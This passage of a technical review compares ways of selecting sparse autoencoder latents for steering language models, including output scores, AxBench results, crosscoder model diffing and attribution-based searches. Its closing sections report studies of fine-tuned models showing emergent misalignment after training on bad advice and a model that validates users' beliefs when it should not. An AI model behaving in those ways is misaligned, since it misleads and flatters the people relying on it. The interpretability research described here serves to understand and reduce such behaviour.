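Arad and colleagues treat the top 20 tokens on this list as a description of the latent. To compute the input score, they collect 20 to 100 sentences in which the latent fires strongly and note the token where it fires hardest in each. The score is the share of those tokens that are among the top 20.

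For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find the listed token that the model ranks highest as the next token. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = (P with the latent raised) − (P without)

The rank hardly affects the output score, because Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and even a rank of 100th lowers a token's score by only 0.04%. The output score is therefore close to the probability of a single token, and a latent can score well by promoting only one of its 20 tokens.

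One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model has a list of variants of "primary", an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered with it at high strength, the model repeatedly output "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A latent for "hair" in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at moderate strength made the model continue "She saw a" with a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

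The few latents with both high input and high output scores can still be awkward to steer with. A latent for "contact" in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22, but steering with it filled the text with "lenses", a word that often follows "contact" and appears further down the latent's list. The latent seems to make the model behave as if it had just read "contact".

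In both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, latents in the first half of the layers tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses. Latents in between score low on both.

Some of this pattern may be specific to Gemma. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* applies the logit lens to whole dictionaries and counts a latent's top tokens as coherent if they are spelled alike, have similar embeddings and stand out clearly from the rest. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 24% and 26% of latents pass on average, with the highest rates in the earliest and latest layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none pass in the early layers and over half pass in the last one.

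The paper attributes the difference to the models' embeddings. Gemma uses the same matrix to turn tokens into activity and to turn activity back into tokens, so an early latent that detects a word also appears to promote it. Llama uses separate matrices, and its early latents look coherent only when compared with the input matrix. Early Llama latents would therefore probably get low input scores even if they reliably detect a word.

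A coherent list predicts some effect on the output. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the paper ablated latents that passed the test and, for comparison, others of similar size that fired at the same position. The latent that passed had the larger effect on the logit of its own top token in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. This result makes the test a promising first filter, since it also needs no prompts, but the paper did not steer with any of the latents.

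### Measuring success with the same tokens

To test the output score, Arad and colleagues steered with each sampled latent on 50 neutral prompts, generated up to 20 tokens for each, and counted how often any token from the latent's list appeared. Without a filter, these tokens appeared about 0.5–0.6 times per text on average. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to 1.1–1.4. Random subsets of the same size made no significant difference.

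The output score and the success measure use the same list of 20 tokens, which makes this result less impressive. A latent gets a high output score when raising it makes a listed token likely to come next, and it counts as a success when raising it makes listed tokens appear in the next 20 tokens. The experiment shows that an effect on one token tends to persist over a short text, but it provides little evidence about whether the list describes a concept anyone would want to steer toward.

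Depth also accounts for some of the gain. Latents in roughly the last 40% of layers already averaged about 0.8 before filtering, so picking late layers would give part of the benefit without computing the score.

### AxBench

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, provides a more independent test. A model follows ordinary instructions while a steering method pushes it toward a concept, and another language model judges the response. The judge gives 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: how well the response includes the concept (C), how well it fits the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

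steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The maximum score is 2, and a zero on any quality makes the whole score zero. A response that repeats "hair" fifty times therefore gets no credit for including the concept.

Arad and colleagues ran this test on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B with 1,000 concept-latent pairs. The table shows their results alongside the published AxBench results for the same model. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights, and ReFT-r1 learns a direction for each concept from labelled examples.

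| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| ReFT-r1 (AxBench) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (AxBench) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting (AxBench) | 1.075 | 1.072 |

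Filtering raised the score at layer 20 by 86%, from 0.293 to 0.546, and the score at layer 31 by 21%. The filtered score at layer 20 was about half of what prompting achieved. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare the filtered latents with the AxBench figure for SAEs rather than with their own unfiltered results.

Arad and colleagues' unfiltered scores are higher than the AxBench ones, which they suggest could be due to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge (they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The order of averaging is another likely cause. Arad and colleagues averaged each quality over a concept's responses and then took the harmonic mean. The AxBench procedure, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, computes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages the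 results.

Suppose one response includes the concept but ignores the instruction, scoring 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the instruction but omits the concept, scoring 0, 2 and 2. Each has a harmonic mean of 0, so the average is 0. Averaging each quality across the responses first gives 1, 1 and 2, which has a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first never gives a lower result, and it gives a higher one whenever a concept's responses fail in different ways. This would not explain the gain from filtering, since the same method produced both figures, but it makes the comparison with LoRA and ReFT-r1 too favourable to SAEs.

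The filter also changes which concepts are included in the average. When a latent fails, Arad and colleagues drop its concept instead of finding another latent for it. Suppose four concepts score 1.0 and six score 0.1, for an average of 0.46. A filter that keeps only the first four raises the average to 1.0, although the model is no easier to steer toward any of them. The AxBench averages for the other methods include every concept. A fair comparison would score prompting and LoRA on only the concepts that pass the filter, because those concepts may be easier for every method.

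The filter is still useful to someone who can choose among latents. It takes about six seconds per latent on one A40 GPU, so scoring a dictionary of 16,384 latents would take about 27 hours. That makes it better suited to checking a shortlist than to searching a whole dictionary.

### Four association scores compared

Researchers who want to change a broad behaviour often steer with hundreds of latents at once. They rank latents by an association score, take the top k and add up their decoder directions, each multiplied by the latent's average activation. They subtract the weighted directions of latents that are more active when the behaviour is absent.

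Liu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the set: the three contrast methods described earlier (mean activation, firing frequency, and both together) and mutual information. The tasks were answering from a passage that contradicts the model's memory, writing positive continuations of film reviews, and avoiding toxic text. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model and task | Mean activation | Firing frequency | Both | Mutual information |
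|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, passage | 68.5 | 68.9 | 70.0 | 69.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 59.7 | 47.4 | 45.1 | 65.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, toxicity | 80.8 | 73.1 | 72.3 | 76.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, passage | 58.5 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 59.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 46.9 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 44.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 73.8 | 72.9 | 73.7 | 71.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, passage | 63.0 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 61.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, sentiment | 60.8 | 59.2 | 56.7 | 67.2 |
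| Gemma-3-12B, toxicity | 71.0 | 73.6 | 70.9 | 75.2 |

No score is best in every case. For sentiment, mutual information was the best score on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B but the worst on Gemma-2-2B. Requiring latents to stand out on both mean and frequency was worst on the first two models and best on Gemma-2-2B. Without steering, the sentiment success rate was about 38% on both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. On Llama-2-7B, steering raised that rate by 7 to 27 points, depending on the score used.

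On the passage task, the four scores were within 2 points of each other on every model. The standard deviation across repeated runs was 1.3 to 3.5 points on the two smaller models, so the ranking of the scores on those models means little. The 80.8% for toxicity on Llama-2-7B should also be interpreted cautiously. Liu and colleagues found that steering this model with larger sets of latents chosen by mean activation produced meaningless text, which can pass as non-toxic. They therefore limited that set to 100 latents, and chose the sizes of the other sets by performance.

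On Gemma-2-2B's passage task, steering without an SAE, by adding the difference between the model's average activity in the two cases, succeeded 60.3% of the time. This was slightly better than any of the four SAE methods, but the same approach did worse than all of them on sentiment and toxicity.

### Are the top-ranked latents the best set?

Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 latents by score, drew another 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. Some of these partly random sets steered better than the top 100. If the score ranked latents by their usefulness for steering, replacing some of the top 100 with lower-ranked ones should usually make steering worse.

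The sets that beat the top 100 may have done so by luck. Each success rate is noisy, so if all 32 sets were only as good as the top 100, about half would still beat it. Still, the result suggests that small differences in rank between latents near the cutoff carry little information about steering.

The effect of set size supports the same conclusion. As the set grew from 100 to 1,500 latents, success usually rose quickly at first and then levelled off or fell. Lower-ranked latents evidently contributed little, and some of them probably pushed the model away from the target.

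Liu and colleagues blame feature splitting. One fragment of a concept may fire often and rank high while another fires rarely and ranks low, even though both directions would steer equally well. Their repair, neighbour integrated feature selection, works as follows for a set of k latents:

- Take the top 2k latents by the original score as a pool.
- Starting from the highest-ranked latent, add each latent to the set together with its nearest neighbours in the pool, measured by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.
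- Stop when the set contains k latents.
- Multiply each neighbour's steering strength by its highest similarity to any of the latents that brought neighbours in.

The repair therefore replaces some of the top-k latents with lower-ranked ones that point in a similar direction to a top latent. It raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, but by only 0.02 to 4.5 points, averaging about 1.4. On Gemma-3-12B, it helped in 11 of 12 comparisons, by about 1 point on average. The choice of the original score often matters much more. On Llama-2-7B's sentiment task, for example, the success rate was 20 points higher with the best score than with the worst.

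A control experiment supports the idea that similarity matters. On the toxicity task with Gemma-2-2B, sets with real neighbours did 2 to 6 points better than sets with random latents from the same pool. But the baseline success rates in this experiment are 1 to 6 points lower than those in the main comparison for the same model and task, and the paper doesn't explain why.

It is less clear that the neighbours are fragments of split concepts. For the top five latents by mean activation on this task, the listed neighbours had similarities of 0.18 to 0.54, well below the 0.7 threshold at which reproducibility studies treat two latents as the same. A latent for strong anger had a plausible neighbour for profanity, with a similarity of 0.20, while a latent for differing perspectives in relationships had a neighbour for programming errors, with a similarity of 0.44. The original ranking had problems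 too, since its top five included latents for medical test results and creative expression, which have no obvious connection to toxicity.

### Gradients and answers to another question

A gradient score uses the model's output to choose latents, so it should avoid some of these irrelevant ones. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this with GradSAE, which averages gradient times activation over the prompt, using the model's own answer as the output. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, they compared GradSAE with ranking by mean activation, using a dictionary of 131,000 latents at layer 9.

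The test used a reading-comprehension dataset in which several questions share a passage. The researchers kept only questions the model answered correctly. They removed the top latents for one question, inserted the top latents for a second question about the same passage, and checked whether the model gave the second question's answer. They measured the match with F1, which is based on how many words two answers share and runs from 0 to 100.

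GradSAE, the gradient score, steered the model better than mean activation at every number of latents tested. With one latent, GradSAE scored 6.4 and mean activation scored 5.8. With ten, the scores were 10.2 and 6.7. With about 51 latents swapped, half of those active, they fell to 4.6 and 0.6 because such a large change damaged the model's output. Steering usually failed with either score, and even in the best case the model gave exactly the other answer only 8% of the time.

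The contrast was much stronger when the researchers only removed latents. Zeroing the top ten latents by gradient reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 100% to 51%, while zeroing the top ten by mean activation reduced it to 92%. A score that is good at finding latents the answer depends on can therefore be much worse at finding latents that produce a new answer. This fits the earlier evidence that attribution predicts the effects of small steering steps well but those of large steps poorly.

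Swapping answers also differs from steering toward a concept. To swap answers, the researchers had to run the model on the other question to find which latents to insert and how strongly. Someone who wants a model to mention baseball in every reply has no equivalent prompt to run unless they already have a text that produces the desired behaviour.

### Change in token confidence

Wang and colleagues proposed a score that ignores which tokens a latent promotes. They give the model a neutral prompt, amplify one latent and measure how much the model's confidence in its top choice changes:

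change in token confidence = ln(p before) − ln(p after)

where p is the probability of whichever token is most likely. They select latents for which this number is far from zero in either direction. If the top probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the change is −1.39, and if it falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the change is +1.39. Both latents get the same rank, although one has made the model more certain and the other less. A latent that makes the model confidently write something unrelated to its label would also score high.

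The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six sparsity levels, and tested each SAE on 100 concepts with the AxBench procedure. The average steering scores were as follows.

| Model | No selection | Output score | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average gain of 52.5% over the output score, but these figures imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average. In the same figures, selecting features by output score raised steering scores by 71–80% compared with no selection.

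Some of token confidence's advantage may be an artefact of the selection procedure. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues formed several subsets, such as the one to five latents with the largest rise or fall in confidence, or the most extreme 1–20% in either direction. They scored the subsets for steering and kept the best, which favours subsets that scored well by chance. For the output score, they used a subset of the same size, but apparently did not test which size worked best for that score.

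They also asked whether more interpretable SAEs steer better. Across the 90 SAEs, steering scores correlated weakly with the accuracy of automatic explanations (Kendall's tau 0.30). The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and disappeared in the least sparse ones. Interpretability did not predict how much an SAE gained from selecting latents by token confidence (tau −0.07). They interpret this as a widening gap between interpretability and usefulness, but gains are percentages of each SAE's starting score. An interpretable SAE that already steered well had less room to improve, so it could show a small gain and still steer best.

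### Predicting the required strength from decoder directions

Researchers must also choose how strongly to steer, which usually means trying many values for each latent. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tested whether the arrangement of decoder directions predicts the strength a latent needs. Their main measure is neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Computing it requires no prompts or model runs.

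They studied refusal. For each model, they took the 300 latents with the largest difference in firing frequency between safety-related and neutral prompts, and discarded any that barely changed the model's output when raised. They steered with each remaining latent at strengths from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the lowest strength that increased the refusal rate on 100 prompts by at least 10 percentage points.

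Latents in denser neighbourhoods tended to need less strength, so most of the correlations below are negative.

| Model and layer | Latents that reached the target | Rank correlation between density and required strength |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 88 | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 73 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 73 | −0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 54 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 300 | −0.19 |
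| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 98 | About 0 |

In Gemma-2-2B, the relationship also disappeared at layer 24, where steering often made the output incoherent. In Qwen3-8B, including the 15 latents that never reached the target reversed the sign of the relationship, to +0.28. Latents in dense neighbourhoods were therefore more likely to fail in Qwen3-8B, the opposite of what a researcher would expect from the Gemma results.

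Khan and colleagues attribute the Gemma result to steering one latent also recruiting its neighbours. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 4 units of one also moves the activity 2 units along the other, so less strength is needed if the neighbour also promotes refusal. But the language model receives the same vector whether or not the dictionary contains any neighbours, because the SAE takes no part in the rest of the calculation. A dense neighbourhood therefore cannot itself make steering easier, and is more likely a sign that the latent lies in a region where the model represents many things related to refusal.

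Their data fit this reading. In Gemma-2-9B, latents that were easy to steer with had neighbours about 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction. However, they computed that direction by averaging the decoder directions of the selected latents, so it points toward where many of those latents lie. A refusal direction from a separate source would give a better test. The latent's own alignment with that direction might also predict the required steering strength better than its neighbours' alignment does.

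The score ranks latents but can't predict how much strength each one needs, partly because most latents in Gemma-2-2B reached the target at one of three strengths (2, 3 or 5). It also applies to latents that had already passed a test of their effect on the output. Khan and colleagues did not measure what else changed in the model's replies, so a latent that needs little strength may not steer well.

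### Matching latents to labels

Most of these methods start with an automatic description of each latent. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced those descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, they measured how often each latent fired in each post. If the frequency exceeded a threshold, they counted the latent as predicting the tag.

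They scored each match with a version of F1 that penalizes false alarms more heavily. For a tag that appears on 1% of posts, their settings count each false alarm about ten times. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". One latent flags 90 of them and 60 other posts, and another flags 50 of them and only 5 others. The first latent has the higher ordinary F1 (0.72 to 0.65), but the second has the higher adjusted score (0.50 to 0.23) because it rarely flags posts without the tag.

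They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. Steering with these latents came close to the published AxBench score for LoRA on several sites, at both layers they tested (17 and 32). It was much better than the published result for SAEs but worse than prompting. The claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" is therefore true only if prompting is not counted as a simple baseline.

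Removing the output score made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement came from a score based on when latents fire. This may not contradict Arad and colleagues' argument that activations are a poor guide to steering, because the output score's cutoff of 0.001 was lenient. In their results, that cutoff raised the steering score by 27% at layer 20 and 7% at layer 31, but most of the gain at layer 20 came from a cutoff of 0.1. The adjusted F1 score may also have removed many of the latents that the output score would have rejected.

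AxBench tested a similar idea with a much worse result. One version of its SAE method chose latents by how well their activations separated texts with a concept from texts without it. This scored 0.186 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, no better than the 0.191 for the latents originally paired with the concepts. However, AxBench had to find a latent for every concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the 50 best matches. An association score may be good at identifying which concepts a dictionary captures well, even if it cannot find a good latent for a concept chosen in advance.

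Prompting also did better when Jørgensen and Hansen asked the model to include the same 50 tags instead of using automatic descriptions, perhaps because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to follow than a long description. This is direct evidence that AxBench scores depend on the concepts tested. Their SAE results are not directly comparable with the published LoRA score, because LoRA might also improve on the simpler tags.

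### Which results can be compared

Unfiltered SAE steering at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.191 in AxBench, 0.293 in Arad and colleagues' tests and 0.142 in those of Wang and colleagues, who trained their own SAEs. Scores therefore differ between studies by as much as many of the gains the studies report. Comparisons within one study are safer, and they support the output score fairly consistently. It helped in all three studies that tested it, but the gain ranged from modest to 86%, and no study found a latent for every concept with it.

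Liu and colleagues measured success rates on a different kind of task, in which they steered toward a behaviour with large sets of latents and had examples of that behaviour to learn from. Their results show which association score works best for a given model and task. They did not test the output score or token confidence, so it is unknown whether a set chosen by mutual information would do better or worse than one chosen by effect on the output.

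A fair test would fix the list of concepts first, use each score to pick a latent for every concept, and count a concept as a failure if the score yields no suitable latent. It would tune the steering strength on some prompts and measure success on others, use the same judge throughout, and test prompting on the same concepts. In both studies that compared SAE steering with prompting on AxBench, prompting still did better, even after the researchers had removed the latents least likely to work.

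## How does the score change what is found in a fine-tuned model?

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, for example to turn a text predictor into a chat assistant. Researchers can use model diffing to find what the training changed, by comparing the model's internal activity before and after. The choice of score matters more here than in ordinary feature-reading, because researchers often treat the top-ranked features as the new ones, or as the causes of a new behaviour.

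### Reading a zero norm as a new concept

One tool for model diffing is the crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both models at once, in which each latent has a single activation but a separate decoder direction for each model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 fired per token. The L1 crosscoder penalized activations and decoder norms, while the BatchTopK crosscoder kept only the largest contributions in each batch.

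The usual score for comparing the two models is the relative decoder norm:

relative norm = ½ × [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

The score is 1 if the base direction has zero length, 0 if the chat direction does, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. Latents that score from 0.4 to 0.6 count as shared.

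The Anthropic researchers who introduced crosscoders in 2024 used this score to find latents specific to one model. If the base model lacks a concept, the crosscoder does not need a base direction for it, so that direction's length should fall to zero. The length can also fall to zero for other reasons, so chat-only latents are not necessarily concepts the model learned during fine-tuning, although that was a natural reading.

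By this score, the L1 crosscoder seemed much more productive. It had 3,176 chat-only latents, compared with 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

### How the penalty creates false chat-only latents

For each latent, the L1 crosscoder's penalty is proportional to

activation × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which this penalty can produce a zero base norm for a concept that the base model has.

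They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept is present at strength 0.5 in the base model and 2 in the chat model, and its latent fires at 1. With squared error and a penalty of 1 per unit of length, the best base norm b minimizes (0.5 − b)² + b, which gives b = 0. The same calculation for the chat model gives a norm of 1.5. The relative norm is then 1, as if the base model lacked the concept, and the base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

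Adding the two lengths makes this more likely. In the example, removing a base direction of length 0.5 lowers the sum by 0.5. An ordinary SAE trained on both models' activity, joined into one long vector, would penalize the length of the joint direction, √(2² + 0.5²) = 2.06. Removing the base part would shorten it by only 0.06.

The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models. One shared latent that fires at 1, with two directions of length 1, has a penalty of 2. Two separate latents that each fire at 1, with one direction of length 1, also have a total penalty of 2 and give the same reconstruction. The L1 loss is therefore the same whether the crosscoder describes the concept correctly or makes it look new.

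BatchTopK training limits the number of active latents, which discourages using two where one would do. It also has no penalty that shrinks small directions. However, it favours shared latents, because a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error more than a chat-specific one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own limit on active latents. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of genuine chat-only latents did not rise.

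### Latent scaling

To detect false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a latent's chat direction is present in the base model's activity when the latent fires. They look for the multiple of the latent's chat contribution that comes closest to the base activity h_base:

β_base = the β that minimizes the sum over tokens of ‖β z(t) d_chat − h_base(t)‖²

They compute β_chat the same way from the chat model's activity, then divide β_base by β_chat. If a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, β is proportional to that strength times the fraction of the latent's firings where the concept is present. A ratio near 0 means the base model represents the concept rarely or very weakly when the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 means both models represent it about equally.

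They tell the two problems apart by applying the same test separately to the parts of the activity that the crosscoder did and did not reconstruct. Complete shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, which raises the error ratio (to 0.5/2 = 0.25 in the example above). In latent decoupling, other latents put the concept into the base model's reconstruction, which raises the reconstruction ratio (to 1 in the example). A latent counts as genuinely chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

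Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test. The table shows how many have a ratio above 0.6, which is a more lenient standard. It also includes four other comparisons between a model and its fine-tuned version.

| Fine-tuned model | False latents, L1 | False latents, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, chat | 2,132 of 3,176 (67%) | 1 of 134 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 1,210 of 2,442 (50%) | 13 of 97 |
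| Llama-3.2-1B, chat | 1,071 of 1,844 (58%) | 2 of 17 |
| Gemma-2-2B chat, medical training | 235 of 246 (96%) | None selected |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning training | 58 of 59 (98%) | None selected |

In the last two rows, the BatchTopK crosscoder made no errors because no latent reached the cutoff of 0.9. Fine-tuning may still have changed the model, since 55 BatchTopK latents in the medical comparison had ratios below 0.4. In the Gemma chat comparison, 979 latents had ratios below 0.4, but only 134 reached the norm cutoff. With BatchTopK, a high relative norm is therefore good evidence that a latent is specific to the fine-tuned model, but the cutoff misses many latents that latent scaling would select.

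Some of the false latents still reflect a real difference between the models. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. In such cases, the chat model was using an old concept in new contexts rather than a new concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders can't distinguish this change from a new concept.

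In the L1 crosscoder, latents that fired more often tended to have higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83). Ranking latents by firing frequency would therefore have favoured those affected by shrinkage and would not have helped to remove the false latents.

### Turning the base model into the chat model

A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting that model's behavior. To test whether latents affect behavior, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the chat contributions of a set of latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own on 512 conversations. A larger reduction in divergence means that the set accounts for more of the difference between the two models.

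Adding every latent reduced the divergence by 59% over whole replies and by 78% over the first nine tokens measured. The two crosscoders did almost equally well, so they captured about the same amount of the behavioural difference. They differed in whether the norm score could be used to find it.

For each crosscoder, the researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm and compared the top half with the bottom half. With BatchTopK, the top half reduced the divergence over the first nine tokens by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half and sometimes did worse. When the researchers ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half nearly matched BatchTopK over those tokens. The L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents, but relative norm did not rank them above the others.

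Someone who read only the top few hundred L1 latents by relative norm would have missed some useful ones. One latent that fires on questions about Gemma itself ranked 2,686th of 3,176 by relative norm, but 62nd by error ratio and 135th by reconstruction ratio. Another, which fires when a user asks for something the model cannot know, ranked 2,598th by relative norm, 36th by error ratio and 91st by reconstruction ratio.

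The BatchTopK result has two caveats. First, only 134 of its 3,176 latents were chat-only, so the bottom half consisted of latents with a substantial base direction. Second, the paper's formula adds the full chat contribution without subtracting the base version, which would count a shared concept twice and make the bottom half look less useful than it is. But the paper's description of the full replacement implies that the base version was subtracted, so it's unclear whether double counting affected the result.

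Much of what the norm score finds in this model may also depend on a few positions in the conversation, the template tokens that separate a user's message from the model's reply. About 40% of the BatchTopK chat-only latents fired mainly on these tokens. Copying the chat model's whole activity on template tokens, and keeping the base model's activity everywhere else, worked as well as or slightly better than adding the top half of the latents.

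Steering gives some further evidence about individual latents. One of the BatchTopK latents fires on requests for harmful instructions and ranked seventh by norm. When Minder and colleagues added its direction to the prompt "How do I make cheese?", the chat model first refused, citing safety and complexity, then gave some general information anyway. Adding the direction of a latent for stereotypes made the model warn about harmful generalizations before discussing cheese. These are selected examples, but they suggest that the two latents affect different reasons for refusing.

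### Two replies from one model, or two models

Relative norm and latent scaling both measure differences between models. The latents that changed most may not be the ones that make a fine-tuned model misbehave, so a researcher trying to explain the misbehavior may need a score based on the bad replies.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested such a score on two misbehaving models. The first had been trained to give inaccurate health information and then also misbehaved on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. The researchers sampled pairs of good and bad replies to the same prompts, 35 pairs from the first model and 148 from the second. They ranked latents by how much higher each latent's attribution was for the bad reply than for the good one, and kept the top 100.

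For comparison, they took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misbehaving model and a separate, well-behaved one. They then steered with each latent on both lists, subtracting its direction in the misbehaving model to see whether behaviour improved and adding it in the well-behaved model to see whether behaviour worsened.

In both cases, more latents from the attribution list changed the behaviour, in either direction, and the average change was larger. In the first case, many of the top attribution latents promoted tokens obviously connected to misbehaviour, such as "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral".

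The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. It promotes words such as "outrage" and "screaming", and the texts that activate it most are long political arguments. Steering with it produced aggressive and often violent rhetoric, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent. It also made the well-behaved models worse than any other latent on either list did, raising misalignment by 53% in the first case and undesirable validation by 40% in the second.

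One latent may contribute to both problems, or it may only make any reply more extreme, which a grader would probably mark down for either problem. Adding the latent to a well-behaved model also doesn't show how much it contributed to the original bad replies.

The two lists also differed in more than the score. The attribution ranking came from comparing two replies from one model, while the activation ranking came from comparing two models. The activation list could therefore have done worse because it included everything that fine-tuning changed, much of which had nothing to do with the bad replies.

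Swapping the scores would not fix this. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compute attribution on the prompt tokens, which are the same for both replies in a pair. The difference in activation on those tokens would therefore be zero for every latent, and the difference in attribution comes entirely from the gradients of the loss on each reply. A closer comparison would rank latents by their activations on the replies themselves, or compare attributions between the two models. Without such a comparison, the experiment is good evidence for the attribution procedure as a whole, but weaker evidence that attribution is a better score than activation.

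The procedure needs only one model, though, so researchers can use it when they don't have a well-behaved version for comparison.

### What an activation filter can miss

Differences in activation remain popular as a first filter because they take little computation. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) uses this filter to find latents behind emergent misalignment, then discourages a model from strengthening them during fine-tuning. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice raised the rate of misaligned replies to unrelated test prompts from 0% to 40%.

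They then selected 20 of about 131,000 latents at layer 20, using 44 prompts that were not in the test set:

- Measure each latent's average activation in the original and misaligned models, and keep the 250 latents with the largest increase and the 250 with the largest decrease.
- Steer with each of these 500 at a fixed strength. Score it by how much it raises misalignment in the original model and lowers it in the misaligned one, and keep the best 40 from each group.
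- Try a range of strengths for each remaining latent, find the strongest that keeps incoherent replies to 10% or less, and use the effects at that strength to choose the final 20.

In a new round of fine-tuning, they penalized any movement of the 20 latents past their original activations in the direction associated with misalignment. At one penalty strength, this reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad advice. Incoherent replies rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model still learned most of the bad advice it was trained to give.

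The steering stages helped. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu skipped them and penalized the 20 latents whose activations changed most, misalignment fell only partially. Penalizing 20 random latents did not reduce it. So the activation filter finds some relevant latents, but its ranking does not reliably identify the most important ones.

The first stage discards over 99.6% of the dictionary, and the steering stages can't recover those latents. A latent that fires rarely but strongly can be lost this way, because its average may change less than that of a common latent with no effect on behaviour. Increases on some prompts can also cancel out decreases on others when a latent's activation is averaged. And a latent's activation may not change at all if fine-tuning works by making later layers respond to it more strongly.

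Ustaomeroglu and Qu use the filter because steering with every latent in the dictionary would be impractical. With one reply per prompt, steering both models with 500 latents on 44 prompts takes 44,000 replies. The whole dictionary would take about 11.5 million, and a judge model would have to grade each one.

Using a fixed strength in the second stage can also discard useful latents. When steering toward misalignment, that strength is 0.7 times the typical length of the model's activity, which is a large edit. A latent that works well at 0.2 but garbles the text at 0.7 would score badly and might not reach the third stage, where the researchers test weaker strengths.

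In a comparison of 15 sets of latents, chosen with different fine-tuned models and different rules for the later stages, there was little difference between sets of equal size. This suggests that the later choices matter less than the number of latents. But every set began with the same kind of activation filter, so the comparison can't show what a different first stage would have found.

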